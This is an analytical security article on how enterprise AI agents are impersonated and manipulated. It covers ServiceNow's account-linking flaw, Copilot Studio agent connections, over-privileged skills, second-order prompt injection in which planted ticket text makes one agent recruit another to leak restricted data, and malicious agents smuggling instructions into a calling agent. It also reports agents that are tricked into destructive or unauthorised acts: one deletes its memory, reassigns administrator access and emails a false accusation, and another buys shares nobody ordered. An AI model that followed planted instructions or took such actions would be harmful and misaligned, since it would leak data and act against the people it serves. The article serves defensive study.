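AppOmni gives 5.0.24 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, while ServiceNow's entry starts at 5.0.26. Both list the fixed versions as 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the Virtual Agent API. A customer on 5.0.24 or 5.0.25 would be wise to follow AppOmni's range, since AppOmni also says that version 5.0.24 introduced the providers.

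According to Costello's write-up, the secret worked where the new providers were active, and the agent came with the AI application, so a customer without that application would not have faced the full chain. He made a broader claim to TechInformed, saying that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow gave the powerful agent to everyone.

ServiceNow said in a January notice that it was unaware of the issue being exploited against customer instances before the fix, according to ZDNET's *Microsoft and ServiceNow's exploitable agents reveal a growing — and preventable* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment of 14 January.

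These reassurances depend on what the records can show. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether somebody impersonated the user who started a conversation. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address. A careful attacker may therefore have gone unnoticed, although no source reports any sign of one.

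### One demonstrated takeover and the platforms connected to it

AppOmni demonstrated full control of one ServiceNow instance, but several commentators described risks beyond it. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, notes that companies often connect ServiceNow to Salesforce and Microsoft products, and warns that attackers could move from ServiceNow into other systems. TechTarget's *News brief*, summarising an article in Dark Reading, says the flaw made it possible to manipulate such connected systems.

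The inference is plausible because an administrator can often use or change a company's connections, and some hold credentials for other platforms. But the result would depend on which credentials the instance held and what access they gave to the other platforms. AppOmni's demonstration included no step on Salesforce or a Microsoft product, so TechTarget's wording is stronger than the published evidence supports.

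### A false owner in a new channel

BodySnatcher exploited ordinary program code, which applied its account-linking rule the same way every time. When a language model has to judge who is speaking, the outcome is less predictable. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an agent that rejected one attempt to impersonate its owner and later accepted another.

The researchers ran agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, and could execute commands. Six named agents worked on two Discord chat servers. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also message it. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

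A researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the matter to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the mismatch, because changing a Discord display name does not change the user ID, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. Ash accepted the display name and a plausible tone as sufficient identification and began to comply with a request to shut down the system. It also followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description, change its own name, and reassign administrative access.

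Discord had authenticated the researcher's account correctly throughout. Ash went wrong by relying on a label the user could edit, much as ServiceNow's providers relied on an email address any caller could supply. The new channel made this worse because a warning recorded in one conversation did not carry over to another.

This single case is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded. The researchers did not record every failed attempt, and they state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. After the two weeks, a researcher used the method again, posing as Chris, and got Ash to email a false accusation to its contacts. Ash ran on one model, Kimi K2.5, so the case also cannot show how other models would respond.

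In another test, a researcher sent an agent text made to look like system commands and administrator tags. The agent refused more than 14 variations and treated the tags as ordinary text. It seems that a crude claim to authority can arouse more suspicion than an ordinary-looking name, which is what a competent impostor would use.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can compare IDs in every channel. This would help on Discord, but other services may not offer a stable ID. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, and the person impersonating Chris persuaded Ash to do so. A check in software outside the model would be safer, because no one could talk the model into changing it.

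### Which fixes would have broken the chain

ServiceNow replaced the providers' secret and removed the powerful example agent. These changes closed the demonstrated route, but AppOmni calls them point-in-time fixes because a customer's own integrations and agents may repeat the same design. Costello can offer customers only limited advice because they control little of the platform. He told The Stack that their hands are "quite tied" and that they depend on the vendor to fix its faults. In August 2026, ServiceNow fixed a separate access-control flaw that, according to Rapid7, could let an unauthenticated user create or modify data.

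Giving each customer its own secret and replacing it regularly would have stopped an attacker from using one string against every customer. The attacker would have needed to steal a secret from each target, and each stolen secret would have worked only until it was replaced. The benefit within a single company would have been smaller, because the linking rule would have been unchanged and anyone who stole the company's secret could still have named any employee. Replacing the old secret with a new one that all customers share would only give attackers another string to find.

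**Verified linking** addresses the impersonation directly by requiring multi-factor authentication when accounts are linked. AppOmni says this would have stopped the attack at that stage, which makes sense because the attacker knew the administrator's email address but did not have the administrator's phone. AppOmni prefers codes from an authenticator app to text messages, which attackers can intercept by taking over a phone number. It also warns that changing the link type in ServiceNow's settings is not enough. The script that performs the linking must also issue the challenge and check the answer, or the new setting may have no effect.

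For calls between agents, a single check when the link is created may not be enough. Dana could enter a code the first time the purchasing agent calls platform B, but she can't do so for every call, particularly overnight. Multi-factor linking stops a stranger from creating a false link. But if B then relies on platform A to identify which calls are for Dana, anyone who controls the integration, such as a thief with A's credential, can name her and use the existing link without another check. B would need fresh proof with each call, such as a signed assertion from the system where Dana logged in.

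**Approval over a separate channel** would fix the confirmation step. The platform would ask the account holder through a channel the caller cannot use to reply, such as a notification in an app where the account holder is already logged in. The notification should state the exact action, and the approval should cover only that action and expire soon. In Costello's demonstration, the real administrator would have received an unexpected request to create a user and could have refused it.

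Costello did not test or recommend this separate approval, so the case for it rests on reasoning from how the attack works. A busy administrator may approve requests out of habit, especially if they are frequent. An attacker might also find an unsupervised tool that can change the administrator's contact details, and then receive the requests instead. The platform should therefore require the same approval for changes to those details. Because each approval delays the work, companies would probably reserve it for actions such as creating accounts and granting roles.

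Removing unused agents reduces what an impostor can do but does not prevent the impersonation. The example agent was dangerous even on instances where nobody used it, because it could be called as long as it was active. ServiceNow's administration tool, AI Control Tower, flags agents idle for more than 90 days and can require approval before a new agent goes into use. If a customer had switched off the example agent, Costello's demonstration would have failed on that customer's instance, but an attacker posing as an administrator could still have called any other active agent.

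Many companies would first have to find out which agents they are running. In a ServiceNow survey of more than 3,700 security leaders, published in October 2026, only 57% of security teams had a full and accurate record of their agents, and 29% had discovered agents nobody had registered. ServiceNow sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in making it look large.

A company with a complete list of its agents still has to decide what to do with the ones it needs. Administrators cannot switch off an agent that the personnel department relies on to create accounts for new employees, and what an impostor could do with that agent depends on the permissions it has when it runs.

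## Whose permissions a shared skill uses

After platform B accepts Dana's request, the tools behind the ticketing agent's skills still have to log in to the ticket database, the mail server and any other systems they use. The account a tool logs in with limits what the skill can do for a caller. That account may belong to the user who made the request, the person who built the agent, or the agent itself.

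### The user's account, the owner's account and the agent's own

If a skill runs under the account of the user who called it, a user with few permissions gains little beyond convenience. Dana could have opened the same ticket herself. Copilot Studio calls this option end-user credentials. According to Microsoft, the agent asks the user to sign in to a service when a tool needs it, and can do only what the user has permission to do there. This protection depends on the platform identifying the user correctly, which ServiceNow's providers failed to do. Forbidding this option would make matters worse, because an agent that reads people's calendars for them would then need an account that can read everyone's.

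A tool can instead use the login of the person who built the agent, whom Copilot Studio calls the maker. If the maker stores their login in a tool, everyone who uses the agent can use that tool with the maker's permissions, but only for what the tool's functions allow. A low-privileged caller may then be able to read a table or send from a mailbox that otherwise only the maker could open. The skill can also gain access without anyone editing it, because a promotion may add permissions to the maker's account.

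People use this option for good reasons. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through an agent and thought one person's read-only access was enough. Microsoft's older guidance, *Configuring end user authentication*, recommends the author's login for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number. If a company forbade this option, every colleague who used Duffy's agent would need suitable access to ServiceNow.

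An agent with its own account can work when nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft gives monitoring network logs and scheduled maintenance as examples. But a caller can then do anything the agent is allowed to do, regardless of the caller's own permissions. WWT's *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra*, a reseller's article, considers this reasonable for an unattended batch job but much worse once a person types requests, because the agent's token isn't limited to what that person may see.

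The agent's own account is still usually better than the owner's. Administrators can limit it to the permissions the job needs, and can see in the log which agent acted. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent in a group, and describes a retailer whose agents for store stock, product comparison and supplier stock can each access only their own resources. An agent can log in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system, for a signed-in user, as itself, or through a user account created for it, but Microsoft does not list borrowing the owner's account as an option.

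In Copilot Studio, however, most connectors (ready-made links to services such as Outlook) still log in as the user, even when the agent has its own identity. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that new agents get this identity automatically, according to Microsoft's documentation of July 2026. The identity's permissions cover connectors but do not themselves grant access to any mailbox or file. Microsoft states that when a connector logs in as the user, the audit log records the user as the one who acted, with the agent as context.

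According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, these permissions cover every operation in a connector if the maker adds the whole connector, but only the chosen actions if the maker adds them individually. For now, Copilot Studio enforces these permissions through the agent's identity only when the agent runs in Microsoft Teams. Custom connectors, MCP servers and tools that call a web interface directly add no permissions to the identity, so an administrator who reads only the identity's permissions list will miss these tools and connections.

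### Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature lets one agent call another. Microsoft (2025) presented it as a way to reuse agents that other teams may build and manage. *Connected Agents*, by security researchers at Zenity Labs, tests what happens when the reused agent has its owner's login.

The researchers built a customer-support agent and gave it a tool that sent email from the owner's mailbox, because messages to customers had to come from the company's support address. Copilot Studio had turned on the sharing setting, as it did for every new agent. The researchers then built a second agent in the same environment, which holds a set of a company's agents and the policies that apply to them. They connected this agent to the support agent and had it send emails, which went out from the company's address. They did not need the owner's password, and the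 support agent's activity page showed no record of the call.

An outsider could not have started there, because the attacker first needed to be able to build an agent in that environment and to have access to the support agent. Zenity Labs writes in one place that every agent in the environment can connect, and in another that a person can connect their agent if the owner has shared the target with them as an editor. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* is more definite. It says that the person making the connection must own the other agent or have it shared with them, and that its owner must have published it. Zenity Labs' example of an attacker is an employee who is about to leave and wants to cause trouble. A guest user or an intruder with a colleague's password might also have the necessary access.

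Once inside, the attacker can give others access too. If the second agent requires no login, anyone on the internet who finds it can send email from the support address. Zenity Labs advises owners to assume that anyone on the internet can reach any agent with the setting on. This assumption is cautious and goes further than the test, which began with an insider's access.

Zenity and Microsoft both advise switching off Connected Agents for agents that have sensitive knowledge or tools that require no login. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told ZDNET that the feature "isn't a vulnerability" but an "unfortunate mishap that creates risk", and that his company had not seen attackers use it. Microsoft told the site that turning the feature off universally would break core scenarios for customers whose agents work together, and that the company leaves that choice to administrators.

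Microsoft's argument is a good reason to keep the feature, but a weaker reason to have it on by default. If new agents started with the setting off, a team that wanted to share one could still turn it on, and Microsoft could leave existing connections alone. Makers who want to share would have an extra step, but makers who do not know the setting exists would benefit.

In April 2026, Microsoft still stated that any agent can connect to another in the same environment unless someone turns this off in the second agent's settings. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a change since.

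Microsoft has, however, given administrators a way to block makers' logins. It released the control as a preview in September 2025 and set general release for 25 August 2026, off by default. If a company had turned it on before Zenity Labs' test, the email tool would have required the attacker to sign in, and could then have sent email only from mailboxes the attacker was already allowed to use.

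The same control would also have stopped the support agent from doing its intended work, because customers have no company account to sign in with. Microsoft warns that the control immediately affects every tool of every agent in an environment, and that scheduled and background agents then fail because no user is present. Since administrators set it for each environment or group of environments, a company could keep its unattended agents in a separate environment with stricter limits on who can build there.

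Giving the support agent its own user account and mailbox would be better than using either the owner's login or the customer's. A caller could then no longer reach the owner's other mail, but could still send messages in the company's name unless the tool also restricted the recipients and the content.

### Related mistakes in Microsoft's list

In February 2026, Microsoft published ten common misconfigurations of Copilot Studio agents. Two let more people call an agent, because its maker has shared it with the whole organisation or allowed people to use it without logging in. Others let callers do more, for instance because a tool uses the maker's login or somebody has pasted a password into the agent's configuration.

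These errors do far more damage together than separately. An agent that runs under its maker's login but serves only the maker gives nobody new access. An agent open to the whole company may be harmless if each user signs in to the services behind it. But if the open agent uses the maker's login, every employee can act with the maker's permissions. Missing authentication makes this combination more likely, because an agent that does not authenticate its users cannot run under their accounts, so any tool that needs a login has to use the maker's or the agent's own.

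Microsoft illustrates this with a help-desk agent. Someone on the support team connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information, then decides the agent needs no login because only colleagues will use it. The security team receives no alert. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten faults.

Several other entries on the list result from neglect. Callers can still use a published agent that everyone has forgotten, as with ServiceNow's example agent for creating records. When an agent's owner leaves the company, nobody may be responsible for removing an old connection or checking whether the agent still needs it.

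Microsoft is inconsistent about whose login tools use by default. It says Copilot Studio configures tools to use the end user's login, but also that some tools default to the maker's. An owner therefore has to check every tool. Copilot Studio warns makers who switch a tool to their own login, but this helps only if they understand the warning and take it seriously.

Microsoft writes that it sees such errors repeatedly, but it does not report how many agents it examined or what share had each fault. Its list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies are affected.

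### What scans of third-party skills have measured

Researchers have measured excess authority in skills for coding agents such as Claude Code. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to teach the agent a task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that an installed skill runs with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. The skill's author therefore uses the authority of whoever installed it, the reverse of Zenity Labs' test, in which a caller used the authority of the agent's owner.

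*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. In 11.8% it found signs of privilege escalation, a category that covers requests for excessive permissions, unexplained use of administrator rights, and reading of stored passwords or keys. Pattern-matching rules and text scanners first picked out suspicious skills, and a language model then judged each one in context.

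The researchers checked this method against 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It flagged 60 skills, of which 52 were vulnerable, and missed 11 vulnerable ones. After allowing for these errors and for variation between runs, Liu and colleagues estimated that between 23% and 30% of skills were vulnerable. But their definition of a vulnerability is broad and includes careless habits such as not specifying an exact version of a software component. They also had to leave out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, which may have included some of the worst.

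A smaller share, 5.2%, had patterns that Liu and colleagues considered strong signs of malice. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a later study that found 73,193 skills on one of the same marketplaces, ran skills to observe their behaviour, and confirmed 157 malicious ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a malicious skill can behave well during a test, but they are a reason not to treat every suspicious pattern as an attack.

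The question of whether a skill does more than its user asked needs a different test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, judge each sensitive action against a particular request. For an action *a* and a request *p*, their definition amounts to:

OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = Sensitive(*a*) and (not Authorised(*a*, *p*) or Unnecessary(*a*, *p*))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out and running commands. An action is unnecessary if the skill can still complete the request properly without it. For example, one real skill tracks a person's working sessions. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill needs to read local records and draw the graph, but it also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect details of the computer and the user's past commands.

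Wu and colleagues' software generated requests that each skill might receive, removed the suspect action and ran the skill again. It confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. On 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. False alarms would make up a larger share of its findings in the marketplaces, where over-privileged skills are less common than in that test set.

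The 9.6% and 26.1% figures measure different faults, so the lower one does not show that skills improved. Neither figure describes Copilot Studio, ServiceNow or Salesforce, where administrators approve connectors and makers choose accounts. The definition in *SkillScope* still applies well to those platforms because it shows why a fixed list of safe and unsafe skills is not enough. Dana's warranty question requires a customer-file request that would be excessive for someone who only wanted to know whether a ticket was open.

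### Reviewing a skill before sharing it

An owner can review a skill by listing every action it can take, the account each action runs under, and everyone who can reach it. For the ticketing agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Account | Who can reach it | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fault report | The user who asked | All buyers, through the purchasing agent | None |
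| Request a customer's file from platform C | The ticketing agent | All buyers, through the purchasing agent | Check the user's right to that file first |
| Email a customer | The agent's owner | Every agent in the environment | Use the agent's own mailbox and allow only the address on the ticket |
| Close old tickets | The ticketing agent | A nightly schedule and any caller | Remove it from the skills that callers can use |

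The list of actions should come from the tools' settings, not the skill's description. If the maker has added a whole connector, the list must include all of its operations, even those the maker never meant to use. Replacing the connector with the two or three actions the skill needs may shorten the review considerably.

To find everyone who can reach an action, the reviewer has to trace each connection back to a person, a schedule or a public link. For example, everyone who uses the purchasing agent can reach the ticketing agent through it. Zenity Labs found no way in Copilot Studio to see which agents had connected to a given agent. An owner without such a list would do better to count everyone who is able to connect.

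The reviewer can then ask, for each person and action, whether that person could do the same thing without the agent. If not, the skill gives them extra access, and someone should have decided to allow that. Duffy's agent does this by design, with read-only data. Zenity Labs suggests asking whether all current and future users in the environment should have the tool, and whether a malicious caller could do any damage with it. An email tool that accepts any recipient fails the second test even if every current user is trustworthy.

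A job can have more than one minimal set of permissions, so the standard advice to give each account the smallest set that will do the job doesn't always determine which permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to services such as mail and files. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal set, and the alternatives always permitted different operations. In Google's tables, 3.2% of tasks had more than one. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 of Graph's functions and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing approvers the alternatives so they can compare what else each one would allow.

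A review becomes outdated when a maker adds a tool, another team connects an agent, or the owner changes jobs. Microsoft recommends periodic reviews and an active owner for every agent. It also recommends reassigning or retiring agents that no longer serve a purpose.

Even an up-to-date list of callers leaves out people who can influence an agent only through the text it reads, such as the customer who typed the fault report. The reviewer therefore also needs to record whose text the agent reads and which actions it could take while reading it.

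## How planted text makes one agent recruit another

An agent may act on what a customer writes in a fault report, even if the customer never calls the agent. In November 2025, AppOmni published a test in which text in a support ticket was enough to expose a restricted record. In this technique, called second-order prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in stored data and an agent later follows them while working for someone else.

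### One ticket copied into another

Aaron Costello, who ran the test, used two agents that ServiceNow supplies with Now Assist. One reads and summarises support tickets. The other can read, create and update tickets and similar records. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

As that user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description. To finish the task, an agent also had to read a particular restricted ticket and copy that ticket's description into the new one. If it could not do this alone, it was to look for other agents that could. When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the restricted text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket.

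No access rule failed along the way:

| Step | What it required | Why the check passed |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user opens a ticket | The right to create tickets | The user had that right |
| The first agent reads the ticket | The right to read it | The agent ran as the administrator |
| The first agent gets help from the stronger one | A shared team and a discoverable agent | ServiceNow's default settings provided both |
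| An agent reads the restricted ticket | The right to read it | The administrator had that right |
| The stronger agent changes the ordinary user's ticket | The right to update it, and a tool that can | The administrator had the right and the agent had the tool |
| The ordinary user reads the result | The right to read their own ticket | The ticket was theirs |

The access rule on the restricted ticket would still have blocked the ordinary user from opening it, but the rule did not cover copies of the ticket's text. Once the stronger agent had copied the text into the attacker's ticket, only that ticket's rules applied to the copy.

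In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the ServiceNow instance could send email, he also had an agent send data outside the company. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly, and notes that the possible harm depends on which tools the agents in a team have.

### Why running as the user did not help

By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. This limits a caller with few permissions, but in Costello's test the caller was an administrator and the instruction came from somebody else. The access rules could confirm that the administrator was allowed to copy the ticket, but not that the administrator wanted to copy it.

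The apparent precaution of limiting the agents to administrators made matters worse, because anyone who could trigger the planted text had an administrator's rights. If a help-desk worker without access to the restricted ticket had started the first agent, the attempt to read that ticket would have failed.

Most companies would find it hard to avoid this imbalance, since support staff need to see more than the people who send them tickets. If a skill runs with its owner's credentials instead, the owner's permissions limit what it can do, but the attacker still supplies the instruction. A platform could restrict an agent to data that both the caller and the ticket's author may see. That would have stopped the copying, but it would also stop an agent from comparing one customer's fault with another's, which is often why a company uses a ticketing agent.

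### The settings that allowed recruitment

Costello's text only had to call for a job that the first agent could not do. Costello did not have to name the stronger agent or know that it existed. Inside Now Assist, a component called the AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of work between agents. When it needs an agent for a job, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

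The search succeeds only if three conditions hold:

- **The language model supports discovery.** ServiceNow customers could choose between its own Now LLM, the default, and a model from Azure OpenAI. Both supported discovery.
- **The agents belong to the same team.** ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when someone deploys them to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant.
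- **The agent to be recruited is discoverable.** ServiceNow marks agents as discoverable when someone publishes them.

An administrator can stop the first agent from recruiting the second by changing any of these settings. The planted text may still work on an agent that has all the necessary tools. If one agent had been able to both summarise and update tickets, Costello would not have needed a second agent.

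ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options.

ServiceNow can reasonably argue that agents should be able to help one another, because customers buy the feature for that purpose and can configure it. But this does not explain why text from a person who may not use either agent should be able to make one recruit the other. The defaults are harder to defend than the feature, since AppOmni reports that users often do not realise their agents share a team. ServiceNow changed only the documentation, which leaves administrators to read it and change the settings themselves.

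AppOmni has a commercial interest here too. On 19 November 2025, it issued a press release announcing AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). The configuration advice in its write-up can be followed without buying the product.

### When the called agent misleads its caller

In Costello's test, the first agent passed a bad instruction to the agent it recruited. A malicious agent can also manipulate an agent that calls it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how this works over A2A in October 2025 and named the technique agent session smuggling.

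A called agent often has good reason to reply with a question. If the purchasing agent asks for the fault report on a pump, the ticketing agent may need to know which pump. A2A supports such exchanges by letting both sides keep the history of a task. A malicious agent can use these exchanges to ask for information it does not need, or to present an unrelated action as a step in the task. It then returns the answer the caller wanted, so the user sees nothing odd.

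Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that called a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The financial assistant's log held 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the answer. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered.

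These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use and says it reveals no flaw in A2A itself. Unit 42 also considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

The evidence is mixed on Unit 42's claim that attacks over several turns are much harder to resist than single messages. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether models make payments they should refuse, found that when attackers used a forged receipt, forbidden payments rose from 1 in 2,184 attempts with a single message to 112 in 2,183 with several. For direct requests to transfer money, they rose only from 1 in 13,188 to 3 in 12,730. An average over all techniques would therefore overstate how much a longer conversation adds to most of them.

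The models' weaknesses also vary by task. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested models against an attacking model that adapted its approach over several turns. The attacker beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.8%. But when the researchers repeated the contests in which the model had to protect a secret from the session, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 30 of 60 and Gemini lost 3. When they repeated those in which the attacker relied on invented authority, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Claude Opus lost none. A company that chose its model by the overall score could pick the one most likely to reveal its agent's secrets.

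A patient attacker may also benefit from an agent's record of good behaviour. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) had models play repeated games with a partner that was always reliable. The four most capable models came to check that partner's work roughly 60% to 85% less often. This saves effort when the partner is honest, but if an attacker takes over the ticketing agent after a year of correct answers, the purchasing agent may be checking very little of its work.

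### Do models obey other agents more readily?

According to Unit 42, this happens because agents tend to trust the agents they work with. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), in which Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make 18 models install malware on a test machine. They gave the malicious command directly as a user, hid it in a document that the agent looked up, or passed it through another agent that had read such a document. The direct command succeeded at least once against 17 models (94.4%), the hidden command against 15 (83.3%) and the command passed through another agent against all 18.

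Lupinacci and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. They counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts, so the percentages do not show how often each attack works. The comparison between routes also rests on only three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, because the other 15 failed every test. Of those three, only Llama 4 resisted the direct route.

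The agents' jobs differed as well. In the test with two agents, one read the document but could not run commands. The other could run commands, and its only job was to carry out what the first one sent. It never saw the document or the suspicious wording around the command. It may have obeyed because that was its job and it lacked the context that would have raised suspicion, not because the request came from an agent. A test that changed only the named sender, and kept the job and the wording the same, would show whether the sender mattered.

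In a further test that supports the same conclusion, the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking a network connection. The direct and document attacks still worked, but the attack through another agent failed on all three because the called model took the network address from the message and ignored the rest. That attack worked again with a more flexible tool that could also start other programs, so its success depended heavily on the tool, even though the sender was an agent each time.

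Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. But several studies from 2026 vary the source of a message, and most do not find that models give other agents special trust.

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar base. An attacker attached messages to the routine data that the models had to read, arguing for switching life support off. One model complied in every trial when its instructions labeled the messages as its own assignment, and refused in every trial when they labeled the same messages as coming from a peer. The attacks had worked well in earlier trials, so the success rates are weak evidence about attacks in general. The comparison between labels is more useful because the attack text stayed the same.

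Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied honest mistakes instead of attacks. They gave a model the evidence for a question and then showed it another agent's answer. Across five models and five sets of questions, this made the models abandon 297 of the 2,667 answers they would otherwise have got right (11.1%). In the worst combination of model and question set, the share was 32%. On some of the questions, relabelling the message as unverified tool output or removing the label made no significant difference, although some of these comparisons were too small to rule one out. Telling the model to put the evidence first did not help either. The content of the message seems to have caused most of the errors, whoever the sender was.

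*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents built on 16 models complied with requests that claim authority at similar rates, whoever the named sender was. Studies comparing agents with people have had conflicting results. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), the four models tested followed answers attributed to human experts more than those attributed to other models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but preferred the algorithm when they had to bet on one.

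The sender's identity can still matter when it fits what the agent already knows. In *ClawSafety* (2026), agents leaked all 40 of the planted secrets when the malicious email came from a colleague whose name they knew. They leaked 19 when job titles replaced names. The result comes from only eight cases, but it suggests an attacker would do better to pose as a familiar colleague than as an unknown agent.

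Dividing a task between agents may be a larger problem than the label on a message. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a GPT model passed on a request in harmful form in about 2% of tasks, but the agent it delegated to fully carried out the harmful task in about 37%. With Claude, full compliance fell from about 20% when one agent worked alone to 4% when it could delegate. The outcome seems to depend on what the first model removes or adds when it rewrites a request. Dana's question is also rewritten on its way to platform C.

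Newer models can be much harder to fool, at least with attacks that worked on older ones. In Habdank's tests, GPT-6 almost never switched off life support in conditions where GPT-5.6 almost always did. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) attacked groups of agents that browse the web and succeeded in 83% of trials against GPT-5.2, 50% against GPT-5.4, 69% against Claude 4.5 and none against Claude 4.6. The exact percentages are unreliable because each combination of model and test condition had only 12 trials. The Claude 4.6 agents still visited at least the first of the attacker's sites. Neither study adapted its attacks to the newer models, which a real attacker would do.

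### Supervised execution and its cost

AppOmni's main recommendation is supervised execution, in which the user approves each action, for any tool that can read or change records or send email. In Costello's ticket test, an administrator who had asked for a summary would then have seen a request to copy one ticket into another, which should look odd to anyone who reads it. Unlike in BodySnatcher, the approval request would go to a genuine administrator, who had no wish to leak the ticket.

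An administrator can remove this protection by turning on one ServiceNow system property. Any agent with at least one autonomous tool then runs all its tools without asking, including those marked as supervised. The property is off by default, so a reviewer needs to confirm that it is still off.

Supervision takes people's time and attention. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, point out that one agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews a handful of decisions. If every read needed approval, staff on a busy help desk would probably start approving requests out of habit, a danger that *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also describes. Supervising only changes and outgoing messages would produce fewer requests and would still have interrupted the copying in Costello's test.

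The wording of a request also affects whether a person notices the problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes chat interfaces that show messages between agents much like messages to the user. A compromised agent can then present a harmful command as the result of a careful joint analysis. Unit 42 recommends asking for approval through a separate channel or through a fixed part of the application that the model cannot influence. A separate channel would also have helped against BodySnatcher. The details in the approval request should come from the tool call, not from the agent's account of it.

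### What injection filters catch

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout Costello's tests and did not stop the attacks. The tests show that someone can get past the filter, but not how many cruder attempts it blocks. The planted text resembled the work instructions that tickets often contain. A filter that rejected every request in a ticket to look something up would also block ordinary customers' requests.

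Some newer defences check what an agent does with a text as well as how the text is worded. *AttriGuard* (2026) replays an agent's run to determine whether the user's request or some outside text caused a tool call. In Costello's case, the replay would have traced the ticket update to the ticket itself. Replaying a run takes extra computing, and a model that behaves slightly differently the second time can trigger a false alarm. This happened with Llama 3.3 on travel tasks that needed up to 18 tool calls.

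*ATrust* (2026), another such defence, cut the success rate of attacks on an agent from 50.19% to 3.61%, and normal performance fell by only 1.67%. But the agent completed just 46.20% of its users' tasks while under attack, so an attacker who cannot steal data may still disrupt work. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The test also assumed that outside services were honest and that the attacker could only plant data in them, so it did not cover Unit 42's malicious research assistant.

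For misleading replies, Unit 42 proposes checking every message from the called agent against the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts off topic, but it published no test of this. The check should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news request, but it may also flag a good clarifying question that strays from the original wording. A simpler measure is to label messages from other agents clearly. In *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a small study, Claude Code resisted attacks over A2A markedly better once researchers added such a label. Labels are easy to add, although Gong and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect much from them alone.

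Filters and models that resist planted instructions also give defenders little warning when they stop an attack. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that when planted instructions failed against GPT-4o, the agent had ignored them in 81.3% of cases and openly refused in 0.7%. An attacker could try many versions without triggering an alert. The same study found that planted text was generally less effective in Jira, a ticketing system, than in Slack, a chat service, so results from one application may not apply to another.

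### Separate teams

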